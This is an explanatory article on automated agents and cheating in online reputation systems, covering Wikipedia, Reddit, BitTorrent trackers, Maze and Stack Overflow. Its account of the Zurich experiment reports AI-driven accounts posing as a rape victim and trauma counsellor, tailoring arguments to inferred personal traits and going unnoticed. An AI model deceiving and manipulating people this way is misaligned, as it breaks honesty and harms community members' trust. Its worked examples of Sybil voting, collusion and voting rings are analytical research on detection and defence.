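# Automated Agents in the Reputation and Reward Systems of Online Communities

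## How points economies work and where software agents enter them

A points economy is a system in which an online community records its members' contributions, turns the record into a score, and gives status, privileges or services in return. The score is often called reputation because other members use it to decide how much to trust an account. Wikipedia, Stack Overflow, Reddit and many file-sharing networks use some version of this system, and software has taken part in it for about two decades. An automated agent, or bot, is software that acts through a platform account without a person deciding each action. An AI agent is an automated agent that runs on a large language model and chooses its own steps towards a goal. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it.

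Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich ran AI-driven accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum of nearly four million members. Members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Anyone whose view shifts replies to the comment that shifted it with a delta (Δ), and each member's delta total appears beside their username. The team's draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure. Language models wrote 16 candidate replies to a post, another model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner after a random delay of at least ten minutes. Some replies were based only on the post, while others also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their old posts. A third group came from a model the team had trained on comments that had earned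 deltas. A researcher read every comment before it was posted, so the accounts were semi-automated and are a borderline case under the definition above.

The accounts' personalised replies won a delta 18 per cent of the time, generic ones 17 per cent and those from the specially trained model 9 per cent, against about 3 per cent for human comments. The accounts also gathered more than 10,000 points of comment karma, the public score that Reddit derives from votes. The team dropped posts that later disappeared, which left 478 of 1,061, and the draft mentions no such filter on the human baseline. The true gap may therefore be smaller, though a filter would need to have a very large effect to close it.

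Members awarded these points under the forum's usual rules, without knowing who was earning them. The moderators announced the affair in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), telling members that the rules forbid undisclosed bots and that the accounts had posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) coded 1,532 of the comments and found that 43 per cent included a first-person claim to some identity or experience. A delta is supposed to show that a good argument changed someone's view, but some of these may have been awarded because of an invented identity or experience.

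*Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the researchers started 34 accounts and that Reddit's defences shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, hiding their posts from everyone else. The other 13 kept posting. According to the draft, no user voiced a suspicion that AI had written the accounts' comments, and the moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers wrote to them in March 2025.

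### The four parts

Every points economy has a record of contributions, a rule that turns the record into a score, rewards based on the score, and checks on the record. *Taxonomy of trust* (Marti and Garcia-Molina, 2006) divides the reputation systems of peer-to-peer networks, where members' computers serve one another directly, into gathering, scoring and response, which correspond to the record, the rule and the rewards. The checks need separate treatment because even a sound rule gives a worthless score if members can falsify the record.

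*A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, 2009) calls ratings by other members a manual source of reputation data, and direct measurements, such as whether a transfer succeeded, an automatic one. Deltas and upvotes are manual by this definition. The simplest scoring rule in the survey adds up all feedback, counting each positive piece as +1 and each negative piece as −1. Counting only positive feedback stops members from lowering a rival's score with false complaints, but it also stops honest members from marking down an account that promotes itself. Under either rule, giving old feedback as much weight as new lets a long good record shield an account that has recently turned bad.

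The four parts look different from place to place:

- Wikipedia logs every edit. On the English edition an account that is four days old and has made ten edits gains the right to change many protected pages, 500 edits and 30 days open more of them, and administrators grant stronger rights by hand. Other editors check the record by reverting, that is, undoing, bad edits.
- Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, turns votes on posts into reputation, "a rough measurement of how much the community trusts you" in the words of Stack Internal's *What is reputation?*, a help page for the company's workplace product. On the public site a member needs 1,500 points to create a new subject tag and 3,000, along with certain badges, to stand for moderator, according to Meta Stack Exchange, the network's forum about itself.
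- Reddit computes karma from votes by a formula of its own, and Search Engine Journal notes that one upvote does not always equal one point. Some communities admit only accounts above a minimum karma, and a member's upvotes on their own posts add nothing, as Android Authority explains.
- A private tracker, a members-only site for the file-sharing system BitTorrent, records how much each member uploads and downloads. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the share ratio, so a member who has sent 30 gigabytes and taken 40 stands at 0.75. Members whose ratio falls too low lose the right to download.

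### Goodhart's law

Hoffman and colleagues judge a reputation system by how well its scores predict future dealings with an account. Attaching rewards to those scores can weaken their predictive value. Writing on British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording in 1997: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

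An edit count gives some indication of an editor's experience as long as people edit for reasons other than raising the count. If the 500th edit earns a privilege, some members will make 500 trivial edits to get it. Their count will be the same as a diligent newcomer's but much less predictive. When raising the score takes about as much effort as doing useful work, most people may as well do the useful work. The problem arises when there is an easier way to raise the score, and much of the history of cheating in points economies consists of people finding easier ways.

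### Sybil accounts, collusion and whitewashing

Three of these routes have standard names. People took all of them by hand long before language models, and software only makes them cheaper.

Sybil accounts are several accounts that one party controls and presents as separate members. If someone opens *k* accounts, and each posts once and upvotes every other account's post, the group collects *k*(*k* − 1) votes, which is 20 for five accounts, 90 for ten and 2,450 for fifty. Doubling the number of accounts roughly quadruples the votes, so it matters a great deal how hard it is to open an account. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes identities as "essentially free" in an open peer-to-peer network, where an identity is just a cryptographic key. Opening accounts is harder on a site that asks for a telephone number. The Zurich accounts were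 Sybil accounts, since one team presented them as unrelated people, but they won their deltas from strangers, not from one another.

Accounts collude when they act together to gain points they could not earn separately. The accounts may belong to different people. Two colleagues who upvote each other's answers every morning are colluding, and a larger group that does so repeatedly is a voting ring. Proof that an exchange took place does little to reveal collusion, because colluders really do carry out the exchanges that earn them credit, only more often than honest members do. Hoffman and colleagues point out that finding a tightly knit group of a given size in a network of interactions is an NP-complete problem, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Investigators therefore use rules of thumb, such as looking for accounts that deal almost exclusively with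 one another. A ring can make that test less effective by also dealing honestly with outsiders.

Whitewashing is dropping an account with a bad or spent record and starting again with a new one. A member with a score of −40 can return to zero within a minute by registering again. The benefit depends on the scoring rule. If only complaints count, zero is the best possible score, and a new account ranks equally with a ten-year member who has never drawn a complaint. If good conduct also earns points, starting over means giving those points up. The usual defence is to distrust all newcomers until they have "paid their dues". *Manipulation-resistant reputation* counts this as an unavoidable social cost, since it burdens honest newcomers too. Reddit communities that require a minimum karma score use this defence. It also fails against an account that patiently builds trust and then exploits it.

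### What changes when the member is software

Requirements of this kind take up people's time, through days of waiting, hours of answering questions or hundreds of small edits. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on communities that people and machines share, from stock markets to Wikipedia, in *Human-machine social systems*. They argued that the behaviour of the whole does not follow from that of either group alone. Their account of how machines differ from people helps to explain why requirements that take time no longer act as a deterrent.

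Writing a passable answer might take a programmer twenty minutes, but it takes a language model seconds. Anyone with an agent can therefore do what Goodhart's law warns about all day, pursuing points rather than the quality they are meant to measure. Readers still have to spend their own time working out whether the answers are any good.

An operator who has one working agent can also add a second with little more effort than registering another account. Adding up votes assumes that each comes from a separate judgement, and Tsvetkova and colleagues report that crowds judge better when opinions are independent or diverse. They also report that trading algorithms behave in more correlated ways than human traders, because they react alike to the same public news. Ten upvotes from ten copies of one model may therefore carry hardly more information than one, even if nobody intended fraud.

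Software agents also don't tire. Wikipedia has far fewer bots than human editors, but the bots make a disproportionately large share of edits. Twitter's bots produced more content than people but replied to others less. Many rules written for people rely on the limit to how much a person can do in a day, so a threshold of 500 edits is a weaker barrier to an account that can make them overnight.

The response to praise is the hardest of these differences to establish. Points motivate people partly through pride and the wish to be well regarded, and Tsvetkova and colleagues found no such status effects in interactions among Wikipedia's bots. An agent set by its operator or training to pursue a score will do so without the boredom or embarrassment that slows a person down. Gaining or losing points has little effect on an agent with a different goal, so a community that wants to change its conduct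 has to reach the operator. This is less certain for AI agents because, as the review notes, algorithms that learn from human data may reproduce human biases, which could include a desire for approval.

The review's description of most machines in these communities as simple and less adaptable than people is now dated. It was fair to the scripts that fix Wikipedia's links, but the Zurich accounts fitted their arguments to each reader. The review holds up better on the indirect effects of machines. It notes that people treat machines differently from other people, and that merely suspecting machines are present can change how people behave. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert, research director of a Cornell laboratory that studies online communities, who asked whether r/ChangeMyView could still serve its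 mission if members stopped trusting that they were talking to people.

### Earning points, running the system, or neither

Software agents in a points economy can earn points, count them or enforce the community's rules, and r/ChangeMyView has had several kinds at once. When the Zurich accounts were collecting deltas, the forum already relied on DeltaBot, which The Next Web's *Reddit’s r/changemyview is a template for how all online discussion should be* (2019) describes. DeltaBot tallies the deltas that members award and updates a public leaderboard. AutoModerator, Reddit's official moderation bot, applies rules that each community's moderators write. It takes over menial work, though Tsvetkova and colleagues add that moderators must keep updating it and answer many messages from people it has banned by mistake. A fault in an agent that counts points or enforces rules can distort everyone's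 scores, whereas an agent that earns points wrongly inflates its own.

Many agents have no use for points. Reddit's haiku_robot exists to amuse people, and scrapers collect text. The operators of the Zurich accounts likewise wanted data on persuasion, and the 10,000 karma was a by-product, so withholding points would not have discouraged them.

*Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest count of Reddit's bots. It relies on a small points economy for bots, in which users reply "good bot" or "bad bot" to an automated comment and two websites tally the votes. The researchers used the posting histories of the 3,389 accounts with at least ten votes to group them by timing, language, subject and choice of community. They arrived at eighteen types, including gaming, politics, entertainment and conversation bots and four types that do governance, moderation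 or utility work. The types are only loosely separated, scoring 0.245 on a measure that runs from −1 to 1, so eighteen is more a convenient number of categories than a finding about how many kinds of bot exist.

The trends are more certain. The earliest bot account dates from December 2005, six months after Reddit opened. The number of bots grew fastest between 2017 and 2021, peaked during the pandemic and began to fall early in 2022, more than a year before Reddit started charging for the interface that bots use. AutoModerator, which enforces rules, has posted over 600 million comments since July 2015 and has become about ten times as active as all the other bots that Reddit's users recognise combined.

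Sun and colleagues warn against interpreting the decline as a decline in automation. A bot that users dislike may disappear before it receives ten votes, and a covert bot that nobody recognises receives none. The Zurich team reports that its 13 surviving accounts were in the latter position. The census also misses software that never posts in public, including bots that scrape text or hand out awards.

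## Earning credit without sharing on file-sharing networks

The researchers who ran Maze, a file-sharing network at Peking University, could see every transfer because members' computers reported each one to the university's server. Outsiders who study a points economy usually see only what the platform shows them. In *An Empirical Study of Collusion Behavior in the Maze P2P File-Sharing System*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues searched the complete logs from 19 February to 24 March 2005 for accounts that were gaining points by passing files among themselves. In that period, more than 161,000 users made over 32 million transfers, totaling 437 terabytes.

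### Maze's rules and how members could beat them

Maze gave members points for uploading and deducted points for downloading. A new account started with 4,096 points and earned 1.5 points for each megabyte it uploaded. For each file downloaded, Maze deducted 1.0 point per megabyte for the first 100 megabytes, 0.7 for the next 300, 0.4 for the next 400 and 0.1 for everything beyond 800.

Points bought speed. When several people wanted files from the same member, Maze served them in order of

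*T* = request time − 3 log *P*,

where *P* is the requester's point total and the lowest *T* goes first. A member with more points in effect joined the queue earlier. Because of the logarithm, going from 1,000 points to 10,000 gave the same head start as going from 10,000 to 100,000. Accounts with fewer than 512 points could download at no more than 200 kilobits a second. The highest scorers also appeared on a list that everyone could browse, and the researchers thought this minor celebrity was an incentive too.

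Maze's members had voted to award more points for uploads than they charged for downloads, in order to encourage sharing. As a result, every transfer created more points than it removed. For a 3-gigabyte (3,000-megabyte) film, the uploader earns 3,000 × 1.5 = 4,500 points, and the downloader loses 100 + 210 + 160 + 220 = 690. If two accounts send each other a file of this size, each gains 3,810 points, and they can delete the files and start again. Small files earn less per megabyte, but even at the highest download charge, each account gains half a point for every megabyte that it both sends and receives.

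Someone who cares about only one account can earn more points for it by using disposable ones. A new account starts with 4,096 points and spends 3,450 of them downloading five copies of the film from the owner's main account, which earns 22,500 points for sending them. The owner then abandons the new account. For every 6 gigabytes of traffic, the main account gains 9,000 points, compared with 3,810 from a swap. Lian and colleagues call these disposable Sybil accounts spam accounts. Whitewashing would have been easier for anyone who only wanted to keep downloading, so the researchers suggest that these owners wanted to preserve one account for its status or its list of friends.

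### Four tests for collusion

Someone manufacturing points doesn't need new files, so the researchers first looked for repeated content. They treated all the traffic from one account to another as a link. Of about 4.5 million links, 221,000 had carried the same file more than once. They scored each link by dividing the total data it carried by the amount of distinct data. The score was above 5 for 890 links, above 10 for 148 and above 20 for 27. One user, whom the paper calls Alice, had uploaded the same 3-gigabyte DVD image 29 times, which was worth 130,500 points at Maze's rates. The heaviest repetition tended to occur within short periods and between similar internet addresses, as it would if one person were using two machines on a fast local network.

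In the second test, the researchers looked for accounts that uploaded to each other. They found about 28,000 such pairs, 73 of which had exchanged more data with each other than they had sent to everyone else. These 73 pairs were the file-sharing counterpart of a voting ring, although groups of three or more were rare. The researchers accept that two friends with the same tastes could produce the same pattern, but point out that the pair's scores would be inflated whatever their motives.

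Spam accounts needed a different measure because they download without uploading anything. The researchers identified each machine by its internet address and the serial number of its hard drive. For each uploader, they divided the number of accounts it had served by the number of machines behind those accounts. Most uploaders scored between 1 and 2, and the researchers attributed the excess over 1 to ordinary whitewashing. A few scored as high as 7, and most of the accounts that downloaded from them lasted only a day or two and downloaded from nobody else.

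A member's swapping partners and spam accounts tend to run on a few machines, so the last test measured the share of each member's uploads that went to a single machine. Members who had uploaded about 10 gigabytes typically sent a tenth of it to their main recipient, and those who had uploaded a terabyte sent about 1 per cent. Seven members had uploaded more than 50 gigabytes and sent over 60 per cent of it to one machine. Earlier tests had already identified six of them. The seventh, Nancy, had uploaded mainly to one account and received nothing in return, so the tests for mutual traffic and for accounts per machine had missed her.

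The test for repeated content also flagged an account called Ted, which had sent duplicate files to eight others, as spam accounts do. The eight recipients had unrelated internet addresses, and the researchers concluded that Ted was probably honest. Ted was the largest uploader on the network that month, at 3.8 terabytes, and a member who uploads that much will serve some people who have lost a file and are downloading it again. If Maze had automatically banned every account that failed the test, it would have lost its largest uploader.

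The 73 pairs contain at most 146 accounts, less than 0.1 per cent of Maze's users. The true number of colluders was probably higher, because the tests work best on colluders who do not try to hide. Changing a single bit of a file would have defeated the test for repetition, but colluders had no need to do this because Maze had no defences against collusion at the time. The researchers also had no independent list of cheats to check their results against. They state that they could not establish anyone's intentions or prove that two accounts belonged to one person.

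The logs also do not distinguish scripts from people. A person could send one DVD image 29 times by hand and leave the same record as a script, although the repetition suggests a script. Maze therefore provides good evidence that some accounts behaved as colluders do, but no evidence about how many of them ran automatically.

### What EigenTrust got wrong

Lian and colleagues used their suspects to try out a well-known remedy. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina proposed in 2003, is a reputation algorithm that resembles Google's PageRank. Each account *i* divides one unit of trust among the accounts it has downloaded from, in proportion to the data it received, and *c*ᵢⱼ is the share that goes to account *j*. The score of *j* is then

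*t*ⱼ = (1 − α) Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ *t*ᵢ + α *p*ⱼ.

Trust counts for more when it comes from an account with a high score. The last term gives a fixed supply of trust to a few accounts that the network's operators already know to be sound. The Maze team chose ten such accounts from its user forum and set *p*ⱼ to 1/10 for each of them and to zero for all others, with α at 0.1. A computer repeats the calculation until the scores settle. In principle, if no outsider downloads from a group of colluders, the group receives no trust and its members have none to pass to one another.

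The 9,568 accounts that had uploaded more than 10 gigabytes fell into two bands. The 551 accounts in the lower band had scores about a thousand times lower than accounts in the upper band with similar uploads. The researchers located 14 suspected colluders and found many of them in the upper band, which suggests that the bands did not cleanly separate cheats from honest members.

Some accounts in the lower band were honest. Wayne, for example, had served 722 accounts on 614 machines, most of them at Wayne's own university. Members at that university had downloaded 5.6 terabytes from the rest of the network and sent only 172 gigabytes back. Under EigenTrust, trust flows from downloaders to uploaders, so a great deal flowed out of the university and little came in. Everyone there scored badly, including Wayne.

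Larry benefited from the opposite error. This account uploaded 29.7 gigabytes, of which 29 went to colluding partners. It also uploaded 734 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, to Ted, one of the ten pre-trusted accounts. Ted had downloaded so little that this transfer made up 0.59 per cent of Ted's downloads and gave Larry the same share of Ted's considerable trust. Larry's score rose about eightfold, and its rank improved from 1,905th to 334th. Larry only needed to have a file that Ted wanted, whereas a website has to earn or buy a link from a respected site.

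The researchers concluded that their measure of traffic concentration did better, since all 14 suspects scored high on it and the two local distributors they examined scored low. This comparison is partly circular, because traffic concentration was one of the tests they had used to identify the suspects. The case of Wayne is stronger evidence against EigenTrust because it does not depend on the list of suspects.

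### Share ratios and self-reported uploads

Private trackers generally use share ratio enforcement, which is simpler than Maze's rule and sets a minimum share ratio for every member. CHDBits, a private tracker that several of the studies below examine, required 0.7, while DIME, a community for concert recordings, required only 0.25. Members who fall below the minimum lose the right to download and may eventually lose their accounts, typically after a warning.

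The tracker, however, only connects members, whose computers then exchange the files directly. Amanshauser (2009) explains in *On the detection of cheating on private BitTorrent trackers* that the tracker has to rely on the traffic figures sent by each member's software. Altered software can overstate uploads, fail to report, or make a member seem to be offline. Unlike Maze's colluders, who had to move data to earn points, a member who sends false figures need not upload anything.

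Amanshauser tested two ways of catching members who claim false uploads. The first checks whether reports are consistent within a single swarm, the group of members exchanging a particular file. Every byte one member sends is received by another, so an invented upload makes the total reported uploads exceed the total reported downloads. The second combines members' activity across several swarms. Any member of a swarm could have caused a mismatch there, but a member who is present whenever mismatches appear is a more likely culprit.

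Many people do not cheat even when it is easy. Anagnostakis, Harmantzis and colleagues (2006), in *On the Impact of Practical P2P Incentive Mechanisms on User Behavior*, measured about 700 BitTorrent swarms. BitTorrent encourages uploading only while a file is downloading, by having each computer prefer to send data to those that send data back. Methods of getting round this were already public, but only about 10 per cent of users downloaded at speed while uploading almost nothing. This figure is approximate because the researchers inferred cheating from traffic patterns and did not inspect anyone's software.

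It is also unclear why the other users behaved well. Anagnostakis and colleagues thought they might have been altruistic, careless or unaware that cheating was possible. Most seemed to have left the program on its default settings, in which case their honesty depended on whoever wrote the program. The researchers noted that developers had a clear incentive to build in such tricks, which would make their software outperform its rivals.

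### How honest members run out of credit

Even if every report is true, ratio enforcement can keep honest members from downloading. A community's total uploads equal its total downloads, so its combined ratio is 1. If some members build up ratios of 5, others must be below 1, however willing they are to share. Tribler's *BitTorrent or BitCrunch* (2009) called this a credit squeeze, in which a community performs worse because some members lack the credit to take part.

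In *Systemic risk and user-level performance in private P2P communities*, Jia, Rahman and colleagues simulated a closed community of 1,000 members and 100 files. In their first experiment, the total amount of credit was fixed, and each member uploaded only until they had enough credit for the next file. The researchers varied the proportion of members who began with enough credit for one download.

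| Members who began with credit | Data exchanged (1 = most in any run) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.000 | Crunch |
| 30% | 0.218 | Sustained |
| 50% | 0.777 | Sustained |
| 70% | 0.968 | Sustained |
| 80% | 0.587 | Sustained in some runs, crash in others |
| 90% | 0.001 | Crash |

In a crunch, everyone offers to upload but nobody has enough credit to download, while in a crash everyone has enough credit and nobody bothers to upload. Both usually happened within about ten rounds. When the researchers added members who hoarded credit by uploading until their ratio reached 2, the community always ended in a crunch.

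A minimum ratio below 1 eases the shortage somewhat by letting members run up a debt. A member who has downloaded 100 gigabytes and uploaded 70 has given the others 30 gigabytes of new credit. With the minimum at 0.7, the simulated community survived when 30 or 40 per cent of its members hoarded, crashed at 10 per cent and crunched at 50. The exact percentages mean little for real trackers, which often admit newcomers who bring fresh credit. But members of real trackers do hoard. More than half of CHDBits' members had a ratio above 2 when 0.7 would have been enough.

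Data from CHDBits also show how hard it was to earn credit. When researchers collected the data in May 2011, nobody was downloading in 79.9 per cent of the site's 33,041 active swarms. Jia, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *User Behaviors in Private BitTorrent Communities*, found that the median member had spent 70 days downloading and 1,100 days seeding (offering a complete file to others), with ten files seeded for one day counted as ten days. Seeding for longer had little to do with how much a member uploaded, even among the roughly 15 per cent of members with ratios below 1. The paper recommends a faster connection or joining swarms early. Downloaders do benefit from having so many idle uploaders, and the title of *Fast Download but Eternal Seeding* refers to both this benefit and the long seeding times.

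Kash, Lai and colleagues studied DIME in *Economics of BitTorrent Communities* and found that the advice to join early is sound. Uploads per hour were highest just after a recording appeared and dropped steeply over the next few days. Someone with a slow connection who joined within 12 hours could earn credit faster than someone with a better connection who joined half a day later. A downloader could therefore expect to earn back more of the credit spent on a new recording than on an old one of the same size.

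This difference affected what people downloaded. From 23 to 26 December 2010, DIME did not count downloads against members' ratios. Demand for recordings more than a week old rose by 60 to 70 per cent, and for those more than 60 days old it nearly doubled, while demand for new ones hardly changed. Members had evidently wanted the old recordings but avoided them to protect their ratios. The number of uploaders did not increase, yet they supplied the extra downloads, so there had been spare capacity. The ratio, which DIME had introduced to make members share, was also discouraging them from downloading files that other members were ready to send.

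### Software that earns credit by itself

A program can easily find new swarms that need uploaders and join them early, which is tedious to do by hand. Tribler, a file-sharing program from Delft University of Technology, gained a feature called credit mining that does this. Unlike the accounts in Maze, a credit miner is definitely an automated agent. Its operator chooses sources of files, and the software decides which swarms to join and when to leave.

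Capotă, Pouwelse and Epema, in *Decentralized credit mining in P2P systems*, describe the version of their credit miner that they tested in late 2014. Every few minutes it ranks the available swarms and joins the most promising. It downloads a small piece of the file only if it expects to upload that piece at least three times, and does not download another until it has done so. If the forecast is wrong, its loss in that swarm is limited to the download of one piece.

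The researchers ran the software for two days on swarms from etree.org, where people share concert recordings with the artists' permission. When it chose the swarms with the smallest proportion of seeders, it uploaded 24.27 gigabytes more than it downloaded. The surplus was 11.25 gigabytes when it chose the newest swarms and 1.12 gigabytes when it chose at random.

In another experiment they varied how many times the software had to upload each piece. A target of one upload produced the largest total gain, 15.86 gigabytes, but only 1.08 gigabytes for each gigabyte downloaded. A target of five produced a total gain of 6.28 gigabytes, or 5.92 for each gigabyte downloaded. An operator who cares only about total credit would choose a target of one, which creates far more traffic for each unit of credit.

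Capotă and colleagues then ran 20 miners at once on the same source. All 20 had a net gain, with a median of 1.20 gigabytes in a day. Together they gained roughly 24 gigabytes a day, only about twice the daily rate of the single miner in the first experiment, although the available files were different. Miners cannot create demand, so they have to divide the existing demand among themselves. These miners used a marker to recognise one another and avoid trading among themselves, since passing data from one miner to another might have wasted bandwidth.

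Zhang (2018) rebuilt the system in *Credit Mining* and got less encouraging results. Zhang argued that the earlier tests had used too few swarms, since Tribler's most popular channel alone listed more than 10,000. Many real swarms are dead or already have too many seeders, and a miner has to use some bandwidth to find out which. Zhang's first version downloaded hundreds of gigabytes from popular swarms in 19 hours and only just earned them back.

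The most successful version first downloaded 5 megabytes from each new swarm and downloaded more only after uploading as much as it had taken. In just under four days it uploaded about 124 gigabytes and downloaded 50. Zhang then tried to improve on this by more quickly deleting files that earned little credit, but the gains disappeared. One of these later versions downloaded 264 gigabytes and uploaded 222, which left its operator with less credit than before.

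Credit mining differs from cheating by swapping DVD images because the data go to people who want them. If a swarm has few seeders, the miner speeds up downloads. If it already has plenty, the miner mostly makes uploads that another member would have made, and on a tracker like CHDBits that member might need the credit to stay. Choosing swarms with few seeders reduces this problem, but a miner seeking credit still has little reason to keep old files available, since few people download them. Tribler's developers had to add a separate archival mode for them, which keeps at least two copies of a file available. This mode earns less credit, so an operator has to turn it on deliberately.

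### Signed receipts

Credit mining earns credit through real uploads, but a tracker that relies on self-reports can't distinguish those from invented ones. Tribler dealt with this by having both parties sign a record of every transfer. *Persistent BitTorrent Trackers* (Wicht, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar system for private trackers, which is also meant to let members keep their records when a tracker closes. When police shut down the music tracker OiNK in 2007, its members lost the ratios they had built up.

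Under the proposal, each member has a secret key for signing and a public key with which others can check the signature. When Alice sends Bob a piece of a file, the transfer goes as follows:

1. Bob's software computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of the piece and compares it with the one published for that file.
2. If they match, it signs a receipt that names the file, the piece, Alice's public key and the current time period, and sends this to Alice.
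3. Alice's software collects receipts from everyone it has served and submits them together.
4. The tracker checks the signatures, rejects receipts that are too old or that it has seen before, adds the data to Alice's uploads and adds the same amount to Bob's downloads.

The tracker then stores the totals on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls, so that a successor can take them over. If Bob refuses to sign, Alice's software stops sending him data.

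The added time and fees are modest. Signing a receipt takes 0.84 milliseconds, which adds up to less than half a second for a 1-gigabyte file sent in 2-megabyte pieces, a download of about 1,000 seconds. Waiting for receipts to travel back and forth takes longer, and in simulation the whole process slowed this download by 4.2 per cent. The slowdown is greater for fast connections and small pieces. A faster type of signature cuts the signing time by about nine-tenths but doesn't remove the wait. Wicht and colleagues estimate the ledger fees for 1,000 members with weekly updates at less than $1,000 a year. They have built a prototype, but these results come from benchmarks and simulations, not a working community.

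Receipts would stop a member from inventing uploads to honest people, who would not sign for data they had not received. Wicht and colleagues prove this mathematically, assuming nobody can forge a signature, but the proof covers only exchanges with honest members. If Alice and Bob are colluding, or are the same person, Bob will sign whatever Alice wants. Wicht and colleagues acknowledge that colluders could get valid receipts by exchanging real data. Their design doesn't seem to require colluders to exchange any data, since the tracker checks Bob's signature and the published hash but never receives the piece itself.

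The paper argues that collusion would bring no net benefit because the downloader always loses reputation. This is true of a one-way transfer when both accounts matter to their owners, but not of a swap under the usual ratio rule. Suppose Alice and Bob have each uploaded 10 gigabytes and downloaded 20, giving them ratios of 0.5 on a tracker that requires 0.7. If each then signs for 20 gigabytes from the other, both will have uploaded 30 and downloaded 40, and their ratios will rise to 0.75. A disposable account could also take the loss for a main account, as the spam accounts did in Maze.

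The remaining option is to control who can open an account. Wicht and colleagues assume that the tracker interviews applicants or holds existing members responsible for the people they invite. Zhang left whitewashing as an open problem in Tribler and suggested the usual defence of giving newcomers very little bandwidth at first.

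## Traded votes and false reputation on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow members earn points when other members approve of their posts, so anyone who wants points without doing useful work has to get approval that their posts do not deserve.

### How members earn points

Users earn 10 points for each upvote on their questions and answers. The person who asked a question can also accept one answer, which earns its author another 15. *Gender Disparities in Stack Overflow’s Community-Based Question Answering* (Amendola, Rulli and colleagues, 2026) gives these rates, and *Is reputation on Stack Overflow always a good indicator for users’ expertise?* (Wang, German and colleagues, 2021) lists the smaller rewards and the penalties.

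| Event | Effect on the member's score |
|---|---|
| Someone upvotes the member's question or answer | +10 |
| An asker accepts the member's answer | +15 |
| The member accepts someone else's answer | +2 |
| The site accepts an edit the member suggested | +2, up to 1,000 in total |
| Someone downvotes the member's question or answer | −2 |
| The member downvotes someone else's answer | −1 |
| The member wins a bounty, or offers one | plus or minus the amount |
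| Six people flag a post as spam or offensive | −100 |

A bounty is points that a member offers from their own score for an answer to a question. A member can earn at most 200 points a day from votes, the equivalent of 20 upvotes. Stack Internal's *Reputation and voting* describes this cap for the company's workplace product, and the public site has the same cap.

A new account has 1 point. According to Meta Stack Exchange, members can upvote at 15 points, offer bounties at 75 and downvote at 125. Members with 2,000 points can edit other people's posts without approval, those with 3,000 can vote to close or reopen questions, and those with 10,000 gain access to moderator tools. A false score therefore gives a member some control over other people's posts.

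### Why a vote is hard to check

Colluding voters on Stack Overflow only have to click, whereas Maze's colluders had to send each other gigabytes of data to earn points. The site can confirm that an account cast a vote, but not that its owner read the answer or thought it was good. There is no published fingerprint to check a judgement against, as there is for a piece of a file.

Honest judgements also vary widely. Amendola and colleagues asked paid raters who worked in information technology to choose the better of two answers to each of 184 questions. The raters' choice matched the answer accepted on Stack Overflow 66 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. The raters did not agree much with each other either, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A dishonest vote for a mediocre answer is therefore hard to tell from an honest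 one, so investigators have to look for patterns across many votes.

### Six ways to cheat

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, in *Reputation Gaming in Crowd Technical Knowledge Sharing* (2024), studied how people manipulate the system. They read 1,697 posts from the network's meta sites, where members discuss how the sites are run. The final paper names four types of fraud, but a 2021 version sets out six scenarios. One is the voting ring, and the others work as follows:

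- In bounty gaming, a member uses bounties to give points to a friend. In one reported case, a high scorer put bounties on three questions that the friend had already answered, to lift the friend to a moderation privilege.
- In badge hunting, members stage the conditions for an award. The Reversal badge goes to someone whose answer scores 20 on a question that scores −5, so a ring can post a bad question, vote it down and vote up a partner's answer. This takes at least twenty upvoters, so a small ring would need help from outsiders.
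- In edit gaming, a member makes trivial edits for 2 points each. The limit of 1,000 points stops this after 500 edits.
- In revenge voting, someone downvotes a series of posts by a person they dislike.
- In a closing ring, a group flags a particular person's posts for closure. Members suspected that such groups existed, but were unsure whether they meant any harm.

Voting rings came up most often in the posts, but the researchers had found those posts by searching for "voting ring", so this ranking is weak evidence of how common each kind of fraud is.

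### A ring of three

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo open new accounts. Each asks two questions, one for each of the others to answer, and accepts both answers. They can't vote yet, but each earns 30 points for having two answers accepted and 4 for accepting two. Including the 1 point they started with, each has 35, more than enough to begin upvoting. Each then upvotes everything the other two have posted. Each member's four posts receive two upvotes apiece, which add 80 points and bring each total to 115.

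Each member earns 114 points per round, which is below the daily cap. If they complete one round a day, all three will pass 3,000 points on the 27th day and be able to vote on closing strangers' questions. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues quote a meta post that describes the same first step, in which new accounts accept one another's answers until they have enough points to vote.

Dana and Eli, by contrast, are colleagues who answer questions about the same database library. They often upvote each other because they see each other's answers and know enough to judge them. The best way to distinguish them from the ring is to compare where their votes go. Ana votes only for Ben and Cleo, whereas Dana also votes for strangers and receives most of her upvotes from them. Stack Overflow can make this comparison, but its public data do not include who cast each vote.

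### Finding rings without seeing the votes

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues built a graph in which each member is a point and each answer is a link between the person who asked and the person who replied. They included only pairs in which each member had answered at least one of the other's questions, which left 21,072 members and 50,331 answers in the data for September 2018.

A standard method called the Louvain algorithm then divided the graph into communities. It begins with every member alone and moves members between groups for as long as this increases the modularity,

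*Q* = (1/2*m*) Σᵢⱼ [*A*ᵢⱼ − *k*ᵢ*k*ⱼ/2*m*] δ(*c*ᵢ, *c*ⱼ).

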